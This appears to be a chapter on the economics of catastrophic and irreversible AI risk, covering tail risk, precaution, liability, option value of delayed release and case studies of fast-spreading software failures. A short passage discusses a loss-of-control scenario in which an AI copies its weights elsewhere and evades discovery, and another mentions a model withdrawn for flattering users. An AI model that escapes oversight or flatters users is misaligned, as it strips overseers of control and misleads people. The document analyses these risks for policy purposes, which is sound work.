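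Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, conceded that nobody would pay an infinite amount to avoid a catastrophe. An economist can easily get a finite number by limiting the possible damage or changing the utility function. But that number depends heavily on the limit or function chosen, and the evidence offers little help in choosing. Weitzman still wanted economists to use cost-benefit analysis, but also to show policymakers how much their results change with such choices.

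Nordhaus is more convincing about how general the theorem is, and Weitzman about what to do in practice. Nordhaus distinguishes "strong tail dominance", in which the best policy keeps changing as analysts include ever rarer events, from a weak form, in which the policy eventually settles but the tail still affects it a great deal. He gives the example of planners deciding how far from a fault line to allow buildings. As they consider the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000 and so on, the safe distance might soon stop growing, or it might never stop. For AI, weak tail dominance is enough to make an average of past losses unreliable, even if nothing in the analysis is infinite.

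Growiec and Prettner (2026) have since applied similar reasoning to AI in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They model a benevolent planner who weighs enormous economic growth from AI against the risk of human extinction. They find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large spending on safety, and that the planner may prefer not to develop the technology if the risk can't be reduced to zero. This result can reverse only if there is no limit to how much people gain from becoming richer, because those gains could then outweigh extinction. Assuming that utility has no upper limit can therefore favour recklessness as well as caution.

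### Treating ruin as infinitely bad

Taleb and colleagues take the argument further than Weitzman. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts. If ruin lasts forever, its total harm is infinite, and so is its expected harm at any probability above zero. The benefits of an action are always finite, so no benefit can justify a risk of ruin. They therefore propose a strict precautionary rule that whoever proposes an action that could cause ruin must show with near-certainty that it is safe.

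"The Precautionary Principle", a 2014 paper by Nassim Taleb and colleagues, limits the principle to harms that are heavy-tailed and can spread through the whole system. It excludes small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident would be terrible but local. It includes genetically modified crops, on the grounds that modified genes can spread and nobody can recall them. Weitzman came to the opposite conclusion, reasoning that natural selection has already tried countless mutations, so artificial genes are unlikely to take over in the wild. The mathematics doesn't settle the disagreement, because it applies only after someone has decided that global ruin is a real possibility, and most of the dispute about AI is also over that decision.

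Treating ruin as infinitely bad also makes it impossible to rank the dangers that could cause it. A one-in-ten chance of ruin and a one-in-a-billion chance would both have an infinite expected loss, so a government with money to reduce only one of them would have no reason to choose the first.

### The objection from tiny probabilities

A rule that lets any chance of ruin outweigh everything else seems to forbid almost every action and its opposite. Releasing a powerful biology model might help someone make a pandemic pathogen, but withholding it might prevent the discovery of a vaccine that would have stopped a natural pandemic. The rule therefore forbids both. Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* lists the charge that precautionary principles are either vacuous or irrational among the challenges that lack an adequate answer.

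Eliezer Yudkowsky named an extreme form of the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). He argued that because a short sentence can describe an unimaginably large number, a promised reward can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. In Bostrom's version, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger claims magical powers and offers Pascal any finite amount of happiness. However sceptical Pascal is, some promise is large enough to make paying look worthwhile. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with ordinary facts. A stranger in a pub wants a pint of beer, and the argument relies on the tiny chance that everyday actions could affect humanity's whole future.

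Taleb and colleagues answer that crossing the road risks one life, not everyone's, and the error doesn't spread. They dismiss the idea that scratching one's nose might end life on Earth because nature has survived trillions of small disturbances. This reply works well for nose-scratching but less well for new technologies, which have no such record. It also treats some non-zero probabilities as zero, which is strictly inconsistent with an argument from infinite harm.

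Others would set an explicit probability floor and ignore any chance below, say, one in a billion, which would justify refusing the mugger. But any particular floor is arbitrary, and people can evade it by dividing up their actions. A developer could split a one-in-a-hundred-million risk into a thousand steps, each far below the floor. A workable floor would have to apply to the whole course of action. Weitzman objects to floors because rounding a small, uncertain probability to zero discards what may be the most important part of the analysis.

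Bounded utility means there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. Nordhaus suggests treating the end of all consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, much as health economists put a finite value on avoiding a death. Suppose people consider the worst possible outcome as bad as losing 1,000 years of world output, at roughly $100 trillion a year. Removing a one-in-a-million chance of it would be worth about $100 billion. Removing a 10^(−20) chance would be worth a tenth of a cent, so people would no longer be willing to spend all the world's income to prevent the asteroid strike in Nordhaus's example.

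A limit also has drawbacks, which *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows with a story about a devil. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999. Every trade looks attractive, but after 50,000 of them the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than one in 10^21, and will almost certainly die that night.

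Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices must have one of three unwelcome features. Under a reckless theory, one should accept the whole series of trades. Under a timid theory, one should at some point turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The remaining theories violate the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Bounded utility, which limits how good or bad an outcome can be, leads to timidity. Beckstead and Thomas especially doubt that there is a limit on how bad things can get, because further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

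*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post inspired by that paper, argues that people don't have to choose a theory at all. It holds that formal decision theory fails when values are huge, and that people can then set it aside without being irrational. That may be right about the mugger, but it leaves policymakers without a method for small risks that aren't absurdly small.

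The most useful reply in those cases is to compare the risks of both options. Suppose that releasing the biology model would raise the chance of a ruinous pandemic by one in 10,000, while the vaccines it helped design would lower it by one in 50,000. The net effect is an increase of eight in 100,000, so releasing the model needs a justification that withholding it does not. If the numbers were reversed, withholding it would be more dangerous. This method doesn't forbid every option, because one usually carries more risk than the other. It requires at least rough estimates, and the answer can change when they do. It also fits the AI debate better than the mugger example does, since many people who worry about AI catastrophe consider it fairly likely.

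### Why paying for the damage afterwards fails

Societies often let people take risks on condition that they pay for any harm. The threat of a lawsuit gives a firm a reason to be careful, and damages compensate the victims. But a firm can't pay more than it owns. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed this as "the judgment-proof problem". A firm that couldn't pay the full damages will ignore the part it couldn't pay, and therefore spend too little on safety.

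Imagine an AI developer with $2 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected annual loss to society is $5 billion. The developer can lose only its $2 billion, so its own expected loss is $20 million. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year would halve the risk:

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society's expected loss | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
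| Developer's expected loss | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |

The safeguard is worth far more to society than it costs, but far less to the developer. A richer company would have a stronger incentive to buy it, but much of a technology company's wealth is in its shares, whose price would collapse after such a disaster, leaving less to pay damages. If the harm were human extinction, nobody would be left to award or receive damages.

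Compulsory insurance could help, because the insurer would pay what the developer couldn't, and charging less for better safeguards would restore some of the incentive. But insurers need losses to be mostly independent, as they were for the thousand firms in the earlier ransomware example. Their insurer could expect to pay about $200 million a year and rarely more than $240 million. If the firms all used the same AI system, with a 10% yearly chance of a failure that cost each of them $2 million, the average cost would still be $200 million, but the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $2 billion in a bad one. Insuring more firms that use the system would make the bad year worse. Insurers tend to limit or exclude losses of this kind.

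Pricing is also difficult because many harms from frontier AI have never happened, and analysts may not have imagined some of them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate their likelihood and cost. The proposal is modelled on a US exercise for terrorism insurance. In one scenario from that exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and insurers have to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. The paper accepts that its method wouldn't remove the deepest uncertainty. Terrorism insurance also has government support that AI insurance lacks, since the US Treasury shares the insured losses up to a yearly limit of $100 billion.

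Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that when an AI system does modest harm that could easily have been disastrous, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the larger danger. The developer would then pay for part of the catastrophic risk before a catastrophe, while it still had money. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so the law would have to change, and courts would need some estimate of a disaster that never happened. The scheme also works only if smaller harms come first. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has objected that lawsuits are too unpredictable for governing AI. In 2025 he proposed protecting developers from many lawsuits if private certifiers approved their safety practices. The European Commission proposed rules in 2022 to make it easier for victims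 of AI to sue, but dropped them in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The American nuclear industry is another possible model. Each operator buys private insurance, and all of them must pay into a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and the law limits the industry's liability to about that amount. Supporters value the guaranteed money for victims and the incentive for operators to watch one another, while critics call the limit a subsidy. AI developers could set up a similar fund, but the $500 billion disaster in the example would cost about thirty times what a fund of that size could cover.

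## When irreversibility justifies waiting

Compensation also fails when money can't restore what people have lost. But permanence matters even before any harm occurs, because it affects when a developer should decide whether to release a system. If mistakes can be corrected, the developer can release the system, see what happens and withdraw it if necessary. Otherwise, it may be better to wait until more is known, even if release looks worthwhile on current estimates of the risks and benefits.

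Economists call this reason for waiting the irreversibility effect, and it goes back to two papers. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, imagined a redwood forest that the authorities could keep as wilderness or open to loggers. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Loggers or road builders can still clear a forest later if it turns out to be worth little, but nobody can restore it if they clear it and then learn that it was valuable.

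An ordinary cost-benefit analysis replaces each uncertain value with its average and compares the totals. Henry proved that planners who do this choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk. So the argument doesn't depend on heavy tails or infinite losses, and it applies even to modest harms.

### A two-period example

Suppose an AI system is worth +10 in each period if it is safe and −60 in each period if it is harmful. There is a 10% chance that it is harmful. After the first period everyone learns the truth, whether or not the developer has released the system. Before then, a period of use is worth on average

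0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3

If the developer can undo the release without loss, releasing now brings 3 in the first period. In the second, the developer keeps a safe system running and withdraws a harmful one, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The total is 12. Waiting brings nothing in the first period and the same 9 in the second, so the developer should release now.

If the developer can't undo the release, a harmful system keeps doing harm. The second period is worth only 3, like the first, so releasing now is worth 6, while waiting is still worth 9. The best decision changes from releasing now to waiting, although the odds and payoffs are the same as before.

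Now suppose that the developer learns nothing by waiting. After the first period it faces the same gamble, with one fewer period in which to benefit, so waiting is worth 3 and release is again the better choice.

| | Release now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer can undo release, truth emerges | 12 | 9 | Release |
| Developer can't undo release, truth emerges | 6 | 9 | Wait |
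| Developer can't undo release, nobody learns anything | 6 | 3 | Release |

The last row is a problem for anyone who wants a delay without saying what people would learn during it. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, also argues that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. Most real cases fall between the last two rows, because tests find some dangers and miss others. If a test catches a share d of harmful systems and never flags a safe one, waiting is worth 3 + 6d, which exceeds 6 only if the test catches more than half of the harmful systems.

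With the same payoffs, irreversibility changes the decision only when the chance of harm is between one in 13 (about 8%) and one in seven (about 14%). Below that range, a developer who expects to learn the truth should release at once, even if the release is permanent. Above it, the developer should wait, even if the release is easy to undo. The range widens when the consequences last longer. If people would use the system for ten periods instead of two, the lower figure falls to 1.6%, because one period of waiting then protects nine later ones.

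### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher proposed adding a term to cost-benefit analysis for the flexibility that an irreversible decision destroys. This term, which they called quasi-option value, measures the extra worth of an action that keeps a choice open while information arrives. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the value of waiting when one expects to learn, minus the value of waiting when one doesn't.

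Let v be the system's value in the second period, either 10 or −60. Someone who learns v before deciding gets v if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Someone who doesn't learn it has to decide on the average. So

quasi-option value = E[max(0, v)] − max(0, E[v]) = 9 − 3 = 6

The information prevents a 10% chance of losing 60, which is an expected harm of 6. Quasi-option value is never negative, because a person can always ignore the information.

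It is tempting to compare this 6 with the 6 from releasing now and call it a tie. But a developer who waits can still release later without having learned anything, and that is worth 3. Traeger calls this the simple option value and shows that the full rule is to act now only if

net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value

Here 6 is less than 6 + 3, so the developer should wait.

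Finance has a similar idea that gives a different number. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck defined option value in 1994 as the best result when waiting is possible minus the best result when it isn't. In the example this is 9 − 6 = 3, which the OECD calls "quasi-option value". The information is worth 6 to someone who has already decided to wait, but a developer should pay at most 3 for the chance to wait.

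Economists have seldom measured these values. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to count benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, however, the cost of committing at once, instead of taking a year to learn more, was over 75% of what people would pay for the improvement. These results are too far apart to support even a rough guess about AI.

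### When the effect fails

Release in the example is all or nothing. For such choices, Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that the prospect of better information can only discourage an irreversible step, because the information makes waiting more valuable but can't help someone who has already committed.

Many decisions come in degrees, though. A developer chooses how many users to admit, and a planner chooses how much farmland to pave. Let x be the size of the first step, ξ (the Greek letter xi) what people believe once new information has arrived, and J(x, ξ) the best result they can still achieve. Epstein's theorem concerns the slope of J with respect to x, or how much a slightly larger first step adds to the later result:

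- If the slope is a concave function of ξ, better information calls for a smaller first step, or at least no larger.
- If it is convex, better information calls for a larger first step, or at least no smaller.
- If it is neither, the answer depends on the particular information.

Better information spreads beliefs out. Someone who now thinks there is a 10% chance of harm will end up nearer 0% or nearer 100%. This spread lowers the average of a concave function and raises the average of a convex one. In the farmland case, let x be the land that the planner leaves unpaved. An extra unpaved acre is valuable if farms turn out to matter, and if they don't, the planner can pave it then and lose nothing in the second period. The value of that extra acre is therefore a convex function of the planner's beliefs, so a planner who expects to learn more should leave more land unpaved, as Arrow and Fisher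 would advise.

People who expect better information don't always do best by spending less today, even though spending is irreversible in the same sense. Better information helps them get more from each dollar saved, which is a reason to save more. It also means they need fewer dollars for a comfortable future, which is a reason to save less, and either effect can be larger. Epstein found a similar ambiguity for a firm that must buy machinery before it knows what its products will sell for.

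Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that economists have exaggerated how often the irreversibility effect fails. Some earlier papers had stated conditions for the effect and concluded that it failed whenever those conditions were not met. Narain and colleagues altered a numerical example from one of those papers so that the condition was still not met but the effect held. Their later article, *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2007), finds that the effect does fail when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period for more in another. But Salanié and Treich, in *Option Value and Flexibility*, prove that whether the effect holds is generally ambiguous outside a special class of models, although that class includes all the classic ones.

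The dispute matters less for AI than it might seem. Publishing a model's weights is close to an all-or-nothing decision, so the simple result applies. Decisions about how fast to expand a service, however, need case-by-case analysis.

A more practical difficulty with waiting is that people can sometimes learn only by going ahead. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives even if people wait. Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2024), in *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature*, study an investor who learns faster the more they have invested. Under some conditions the best strategy is to invest gradually, even though none of the investment can be reversed.

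Suppose that only use can reveal whether the system in the example is harmful. Waiting is then worth 3, and an irreversible release is worth 6. If the developer can first run a trial with a tenth of the users and stop it afterwards, the trial is worth 0.3 on average and the informed decision that follows is worth 9, for a total of 9.3, which is more than either alternative.

Releasing a model to a limited number of users first works if a tenth of the users would cause a tenth of the harm, which is plausible for bad medical advice. It isn't plausible for help with a pathogen, where one user may be enough to cause all of the harm. Developers would have to learn about that danger from tests that don't involve the public.

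### Two meanings of "irreversible"

Every loss is irreversible in the trivial sense that time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, wanted a definition that excludes such cases. He also points out that permanence alone is no reason for special care, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but doesn't call for a law to prevent it.

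Sunstein finds two useful meanings of irreversibility. To economists, an act is irreversible if it takes away choices that people might want once they know more. The second meaning comes from environmental ethics and concerns the loss of something unique. When a species of tiger dies out, money can't replace it, because people don't value tigers as they value money. Tigers still aren't infinitely valuable, since people refuse to pay unlimited amounts to save them. Sunstein admits that this second meaning is hard to turn into a rule.

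AI can cause either kind of irreversibility without the other. Publishing a model's weights takes away flexibility, but it may destroy nothing if the model turns out to be harmless. Deaths in a pandemic are losses that have no substitute, whether or not they limit anyone's later choices. Permanent loss of human control would be irreversible in both senses, since people would lose something that has no substitute and nearly all their later choices.

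Environmental treaties often mention irreversibility when they state the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. The declaration doesn't specify how much action is enough, and its principle is much weaker than the version Taleb and colleagues proposed, which demands near-certainty of safety.

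*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) proposes two more specific principles. Under one, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. The American judge Richard Posner argued similarly that modest cuts in emissions now would make it cheaper to stop or slow global warming later. A developer who pays for good security around unpublished model weights is also buying an option, because it can still choose a year later whether to publish them.

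The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst outcomes. Sunstein supports it because people tend to underestimate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and because sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to them. It concerns how much weight to give a harm, while the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle concerns when to decide. A cyberattack that did $300 billion of repairable damage would fall mainly under the catastrophic principle. Publishing a model whose abilities nobody has measured falls under the irreversible one, even if catastrophe seems unlikely.

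Sometimes it is better to give up flexibility. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would choose badly when he heard the Sirens. Sunstein calls the benefit of limiting one's own future choices "precommitment value". A company that expects commercial pressure to distort its judgment might sensibly promise to stop at a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt.

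### Precaution can be irreversible too

Sunstein's own objection to his principle is that acting and waiting often both carry irreversible losses. Rules against greenhouse gas emissions make companies spend money on equipment they can't resell. A country that gives up coal may build nuclear power stations, which bring their own permanent dangers. American courts used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable and readily ordered projects to stop, but they made an exception where stopping would also do irreparable damage. For example, if a ban on a logging road kept crews from removing diseased trees, the infection could spread through the forest.

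Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, study a long-lived pollutant and emission-reducing equipment whose cost can't be recovered. The lasting pollution favors acting early, while the unrecoverable cost favors waiting. They find no simple rule for choosing between the two when there is little uncertainty about how the pollution will build up, but with enough uncertainty, society should cut emissions immediately. They also describe a model by Pindyck in which greater uncertainty about the cost of pollution is a reason to delay the investment. Whether uncertainty favors waiting depends on what is uncertain, so anyone who cites irreversibility has to say which option it counts against.

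Precaution with AI can lead to deaths. If a delayed model would have helped find a treatment, the deaths of patients during the delay are as irreversible as deaths from an attack. Sunstein adds that the burden of keeping an option open may fall on the people least able to bear it, who in this case would be the sick.

A fair comparison first counts the permanent losses on both sides at their full size, then credits flexibility only to an option that leaves later choices open. Mixing up these steps leads to double counting. In the two-period example, the +10 already includes the lives the system would have saved in the first period. Those lives add to the loss from waiting, but they don't give release any option value, because releasing now leaves nothing to decide later, while waiting usually does.

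Delay can also cause losses beyond the forgone benefit. If idle staff and computers cost more than 3 during the delay, the developer in the example should release now. Sometimes the opportunity disappears, perhaps because the team breaks up or the disease that the model could have treated has already done its damage. If the chance of that is more than one in three, waiting is worth less than 6, and releasing now is again the better choice.

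Suppose that testing a drug-design model for six months would lead to 1,000 deaths by delaying its release. Releasing it untested would carry a one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 20 million people, or 2,000 deaths on average. If testing would let the developer find and fix four out of five dangerous flaws, that average falls to 400. Testing then leads to 1,400 expected deaths, including those from the delay, compared with 2,000 for immediate release, so the developer should test. If the developer would find and fix only two flaws in five, testing leads to 2,200 expected deaths and immediate release is better.

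In this calculation, both kinds of death are equally final, and the result depends on how much the tests would find. Someone who accepts the catastrophic principle would also give extra weight to the 20 million, which could justify testing in the second case too. But that extra weight is a judgment about severity and should be defended as one.

### How hard AI events are to undo

The option value of waiting depends on what it would take to undo an act, which varies greatly for frontier AI. It helps to consider stopping the cause separately from repairing the harm, because people can sometimes do one without the other.

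| Event | Stopping the cause | Repairing the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a hosted model | Hours or days | Depends on what users have already done |
| Publication or theft of weights | Not feasible once copies spread | Depends on what people do with them |
| Release of a pathogen | Sometimes feasible, from months to many decades | Impossible for deaths |
| Loss of control, system still on known machines | Probably feasible | Depends on what it has done |
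| Loss of control, copies elsewhere | Possibly not feasible | Possibly not feasible |
| An institution's dependence on AI | Months or years | Mostly feasible, at a cost |

**Withdrawing a hosted model.** A hosted model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and users reach it over the internet, so the developer can switch it off or go back to an older version. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days because the new version flattered people too much. Releasing a hosted model is the easiest of these events to undo, but withdrawing it doesn't take back the answers it has already given. If the danger is that a single answer helps someone make a weapon, hosting a model may be nearly as irreversible as publishing it, and the 12 in the example is the wrong number to use.

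Recalling a model's published weights would require finding and erasing every copy, including those held by people unwilling to cooperate. Erasing 99.9% of 10,000 copies would leave ten, and anyone who had one could make more. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating. Stolen weights may be in fewer hands, since a thief might want to keep them private. Police could conceivably seize every copy, but they could hardly be sure they had.

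For practical purposes both are irreversible, because copies of the weights cannot be recalled. Old weights become less dangerous as defences improve, and the largest models need expensive hardware to run, but the copies remain in circulation.

Publishing also lets outside researchers study and modify the model, and its users don't have to depend on one company. A developer can get some of the value while waiting by hosting the model first. Suppose that a hosted version of the system in the example is worth only 8 a period when safe, instead of 10, and is just as bad when harmful. Hosting it for the first period and publishing it only if it proves safe is worth 1.2 + 9 = 10.2, compared with 6 for publishing at once. This is a strong argument for hosting first whenever the developer can withdraw the hosted version and stop the harm. The argument is weaker if equally capable weights are already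 public, because waiting then protects much less. The developer never chooses theft, so the precaution against it has to be security that is in place before the weights exist.

The deaths caused by a pathogen release are irreversible. How feasible it is to eliminate the pathogen afterwards depends mostly on how it spreads. Britain tested anthrax on Gruinard, a small Scottish island, during the Second World War, and the island stayed off limits until 1990, after workers had treated the soil with formaldehyde. In 2003 health authorities ended the first SARS outbreak within months by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. Smallpox was far harder to eliminate, and the world got rid of it only in the late 1970s, more than 180 years after Edward Jenner's first vaccination.

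**Regaining control of an autonomous system.** If the system runs only on machines that its developer can find and disconnect, regaining control may be no harder than withdrawing a hosted model. If it has copied its weights elsewhere, the developer faces all the problems of stolen weights, and the copies may also act to avoid discovery. People would have to find every copy, cut it off from money and computing power, and confirm that none was left. Conficker, a much simpler self-copying program that appeared in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers a decade later. Nobody has had to recover from a serious loss of control over AI, so this grade is the least certain and might range from an afternoon's work to impossible.

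If a tax office dismissed its examiners and let AI assess every return, going back would mean hiring and training new examiners, rewriting procedures, and working through a backlog while the new staff learned. That is feasible but could take years, so the harm is partly reversible. Rebuilding becomes harder once the last people who remember the old system have retired. In 2020, the governor of New Jersey appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from around 1960, because the state's unemployment system still ran on it.

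The obstacles are also psychological. In a 1989 case that Sunstein discusses, the American judge Stephen Breyer noted that officials are reluctant to tear down a finished project, and he saw this as a reason for courts to step in early. Dependence on AI can develop without anything like a building permit, through many small decisions that each seem easy to reverse. The tax office could keep its option open fairly cheaply by retaining some examiners to assess a sample of returns by hand every year.

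## When harm spreads faster than people can respond

A failure that people know how to undo can still do unacceptable damage if it grows while they decide what to do. Correction works only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to unacceptable harm

The left side is the response time. The right side is the time available to respond, which depends on what people are willing to accept. The same outage might leave a newspaper a day to respond and an intensive care unit a few minutes.

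### A failure that doubles every 10 minutes

Suppose a hostile program starts on one machine and the number of machines running it doubles every 10 minutes. After t minutes the number is

2^(t/10)

If an intrusion starts on one machine and the number affected doubles every 10 minutes, it reaches eight machines after 30 minutes, about 1,000 after 100 minutes and about a million after 200. Many IT departments would be pleased to detect, understand and stop an intrusion within four hours, but this one would have reached a million machines 40 minutes before then. An organisation willing to lose twice as many machines gains only 10 more minutes to respond.

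Extra staff can't make up for a late start either. Suppose each technician repairs one machine every 10 minutes, and in that time each machine still running the program passes it to another. Then 1,000 technicians can shrink the outbreak only if they start before it reaches 1,000 machines, which takes about 100 minutes. Doubling the staff to 2,000 gives them 10 more minutes. A team that started after four hours would need almost 17 million technicians.

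Cutting the network connection would be better, and takes one person a few seconds. But that person has to know about the problem, be sure enough of it to disconnect paying customers, and have the authority to do so. Adding staff doesn't make this faster, and may make it slower if more people have to agree.

When an emergency would leave no time to decide whether to stop a system, the organisation has to decide beforehand. Someone chooses which reading should trigger a stop, and software stops the system when that reading occurs. Some AI laboratories now do this for their own systems. The main drawback is false alarms. If a failure that would cost $50 million happens once in 20 years, preventing it is worth $2.5 million a year. Five false alarms a year at $100,000 each would cost $500,000, which is well worth paying, but one every week would cost $5.2 million, more than the failure itself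 costs in an average year.

### Four digital failures

The closest real event to this example was the spread of Slammer, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that appeared on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that it doubled every 8.5 seconds in its first minute. At that pace, one copy becomes 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. Code Red, a worm from 2001 that doubled about every 37 minutes, would have taken about ten hours to reach the same number. Slammer was faster because the whole worm fitted into one small packet of data, which a machine could send without waiting for a reply. Congestion slowed it after about three minutes, but it still reached over 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes, and at least 75,000 in all.

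Administrators reacted quickly by human standards. According to the same team's journal article, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. This relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Slammer was also very easy to block, since it was easy to recognise and used a channel that few essential services needed.

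Slammer disrupted flights, cash machines and an emergency call centre just by clogging networks. It carried no destructive instructions, and restarting a computer cleared it from memory. Moore and colleagues point out that a worm that spread for 10 minutes and then stopped could have taken hours or days to identify, and that many infected machines might never have been found. They conclude that defences against such worms have to be automatic. However, Microsoft had published a patch about six months earlier, so people had plenty of time to prepare, even though they had no chance to respond on the day.

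An automatic defence worked in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes a report on the crash by two US regulators. According to the report, a mutual fund company's software started selling $4.1 billion of futures, contracts that follow a share index, at 2:32 p.m. New York time. The software set its pace by the volume of trading and ignored the price. By 2:45 p.m. hardly any buyers were left. Duffy (2010), who chaired the company that owned the futures exchange, told the US Senate that the price then fell 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

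The pause covered only the futures. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some large companies' shares, but according to CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, orders moved to other exchanges, where prices kept falling. More than two minutes after the futures pause, shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent. By 3:08 p.m. most prices were nearly back to normal, but over 20,000 trades had gone through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Nasdaq announced that it would cancel trades more than 60% off the market price, which did not help people who had sold at half price.

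Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had no automatic stop of this kind. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. On 1 August 2012, old code on that server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to buy and sell shares. After 45 minutes, Knight held about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. Knight lost over $460 million getting out of them.

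Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where these positions piled up. At the average pace, the positions would have passed that limit in about a second, but nobody had connected it to anything that could stop an order. Staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers fail too.

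Yet Knight's staff had more than those 45 minutes to catch the error. In the hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned it. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't normally read them. The firm had also lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that fault without considering whether its other systems could also send bad orders. It merged with another firm within a year of the larger loss.

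The fourth failure came from security software. CrowdStrike sends its customers frequent updates about new kinds of cyberattack. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that it released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows computers. Withdrawing it protected machines that came online afterwards, but did not repair those that had already crashed. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, explain that technicians needed direct access to each computer to fix it. Extra staff do help at that stage, because the number of broken machines has stopped growing.

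Ten days later, about 99% of the company's Windows installations were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Tully and colleagues detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they could observe. Of the hospital services whose recovery they timed, 58% came back within six hours and 8% took more than 48 hours. Some hospitals lost access to patient records or fetal monitoring. The study measured outages, so it can't show how many patients were harmed.

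| Event | Speed of harm | Response | What people could repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | Over 90% of vulnerable machines in 10 minutes | Blocking within an hour, too late to limit the spread | Computers and networks, but not missed flights |
| Flash crash | Final fall of more than 1% in half a second | Immediate automatic pause in futures only | Most prices and the most extreme trades |
| Knight Capital | Over $460 million in 45 minutes | 45 minutes, including a fix that made things worse | The software, but not the loss |
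| CrowdStrike | Millions of computers in 78 minutes | 78 minutes to withdraw the update, days to repair machines | Nearly all computers, but not delayed medical care |

These cases are famous because they went badly, so they can't show how often harm spreads faster than people can respond, only that it happens with quite ordinary software. Society survived all four losses, which fits the earlier point that speed alone doesn't make a harm catastrophic.

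### Tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He called a system tightly coupled when there is little slack between its parts. Its steps follow quickly in a fixed order, and operators can't pause halfway or substitute something else. In a chemical plant, for example, a stuck valve can raise the pressure in the next vessel before operators have time to discuss the problem. A university is loosely coupled, because if a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take the class or move it to next week.

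Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex, where "complex" means that the parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. Handling surprises requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, but tight coupling requires drills that everyone follows immediately, and it is hard to organise for both. Knight's staff, for example, improvised and broke seven working servers.

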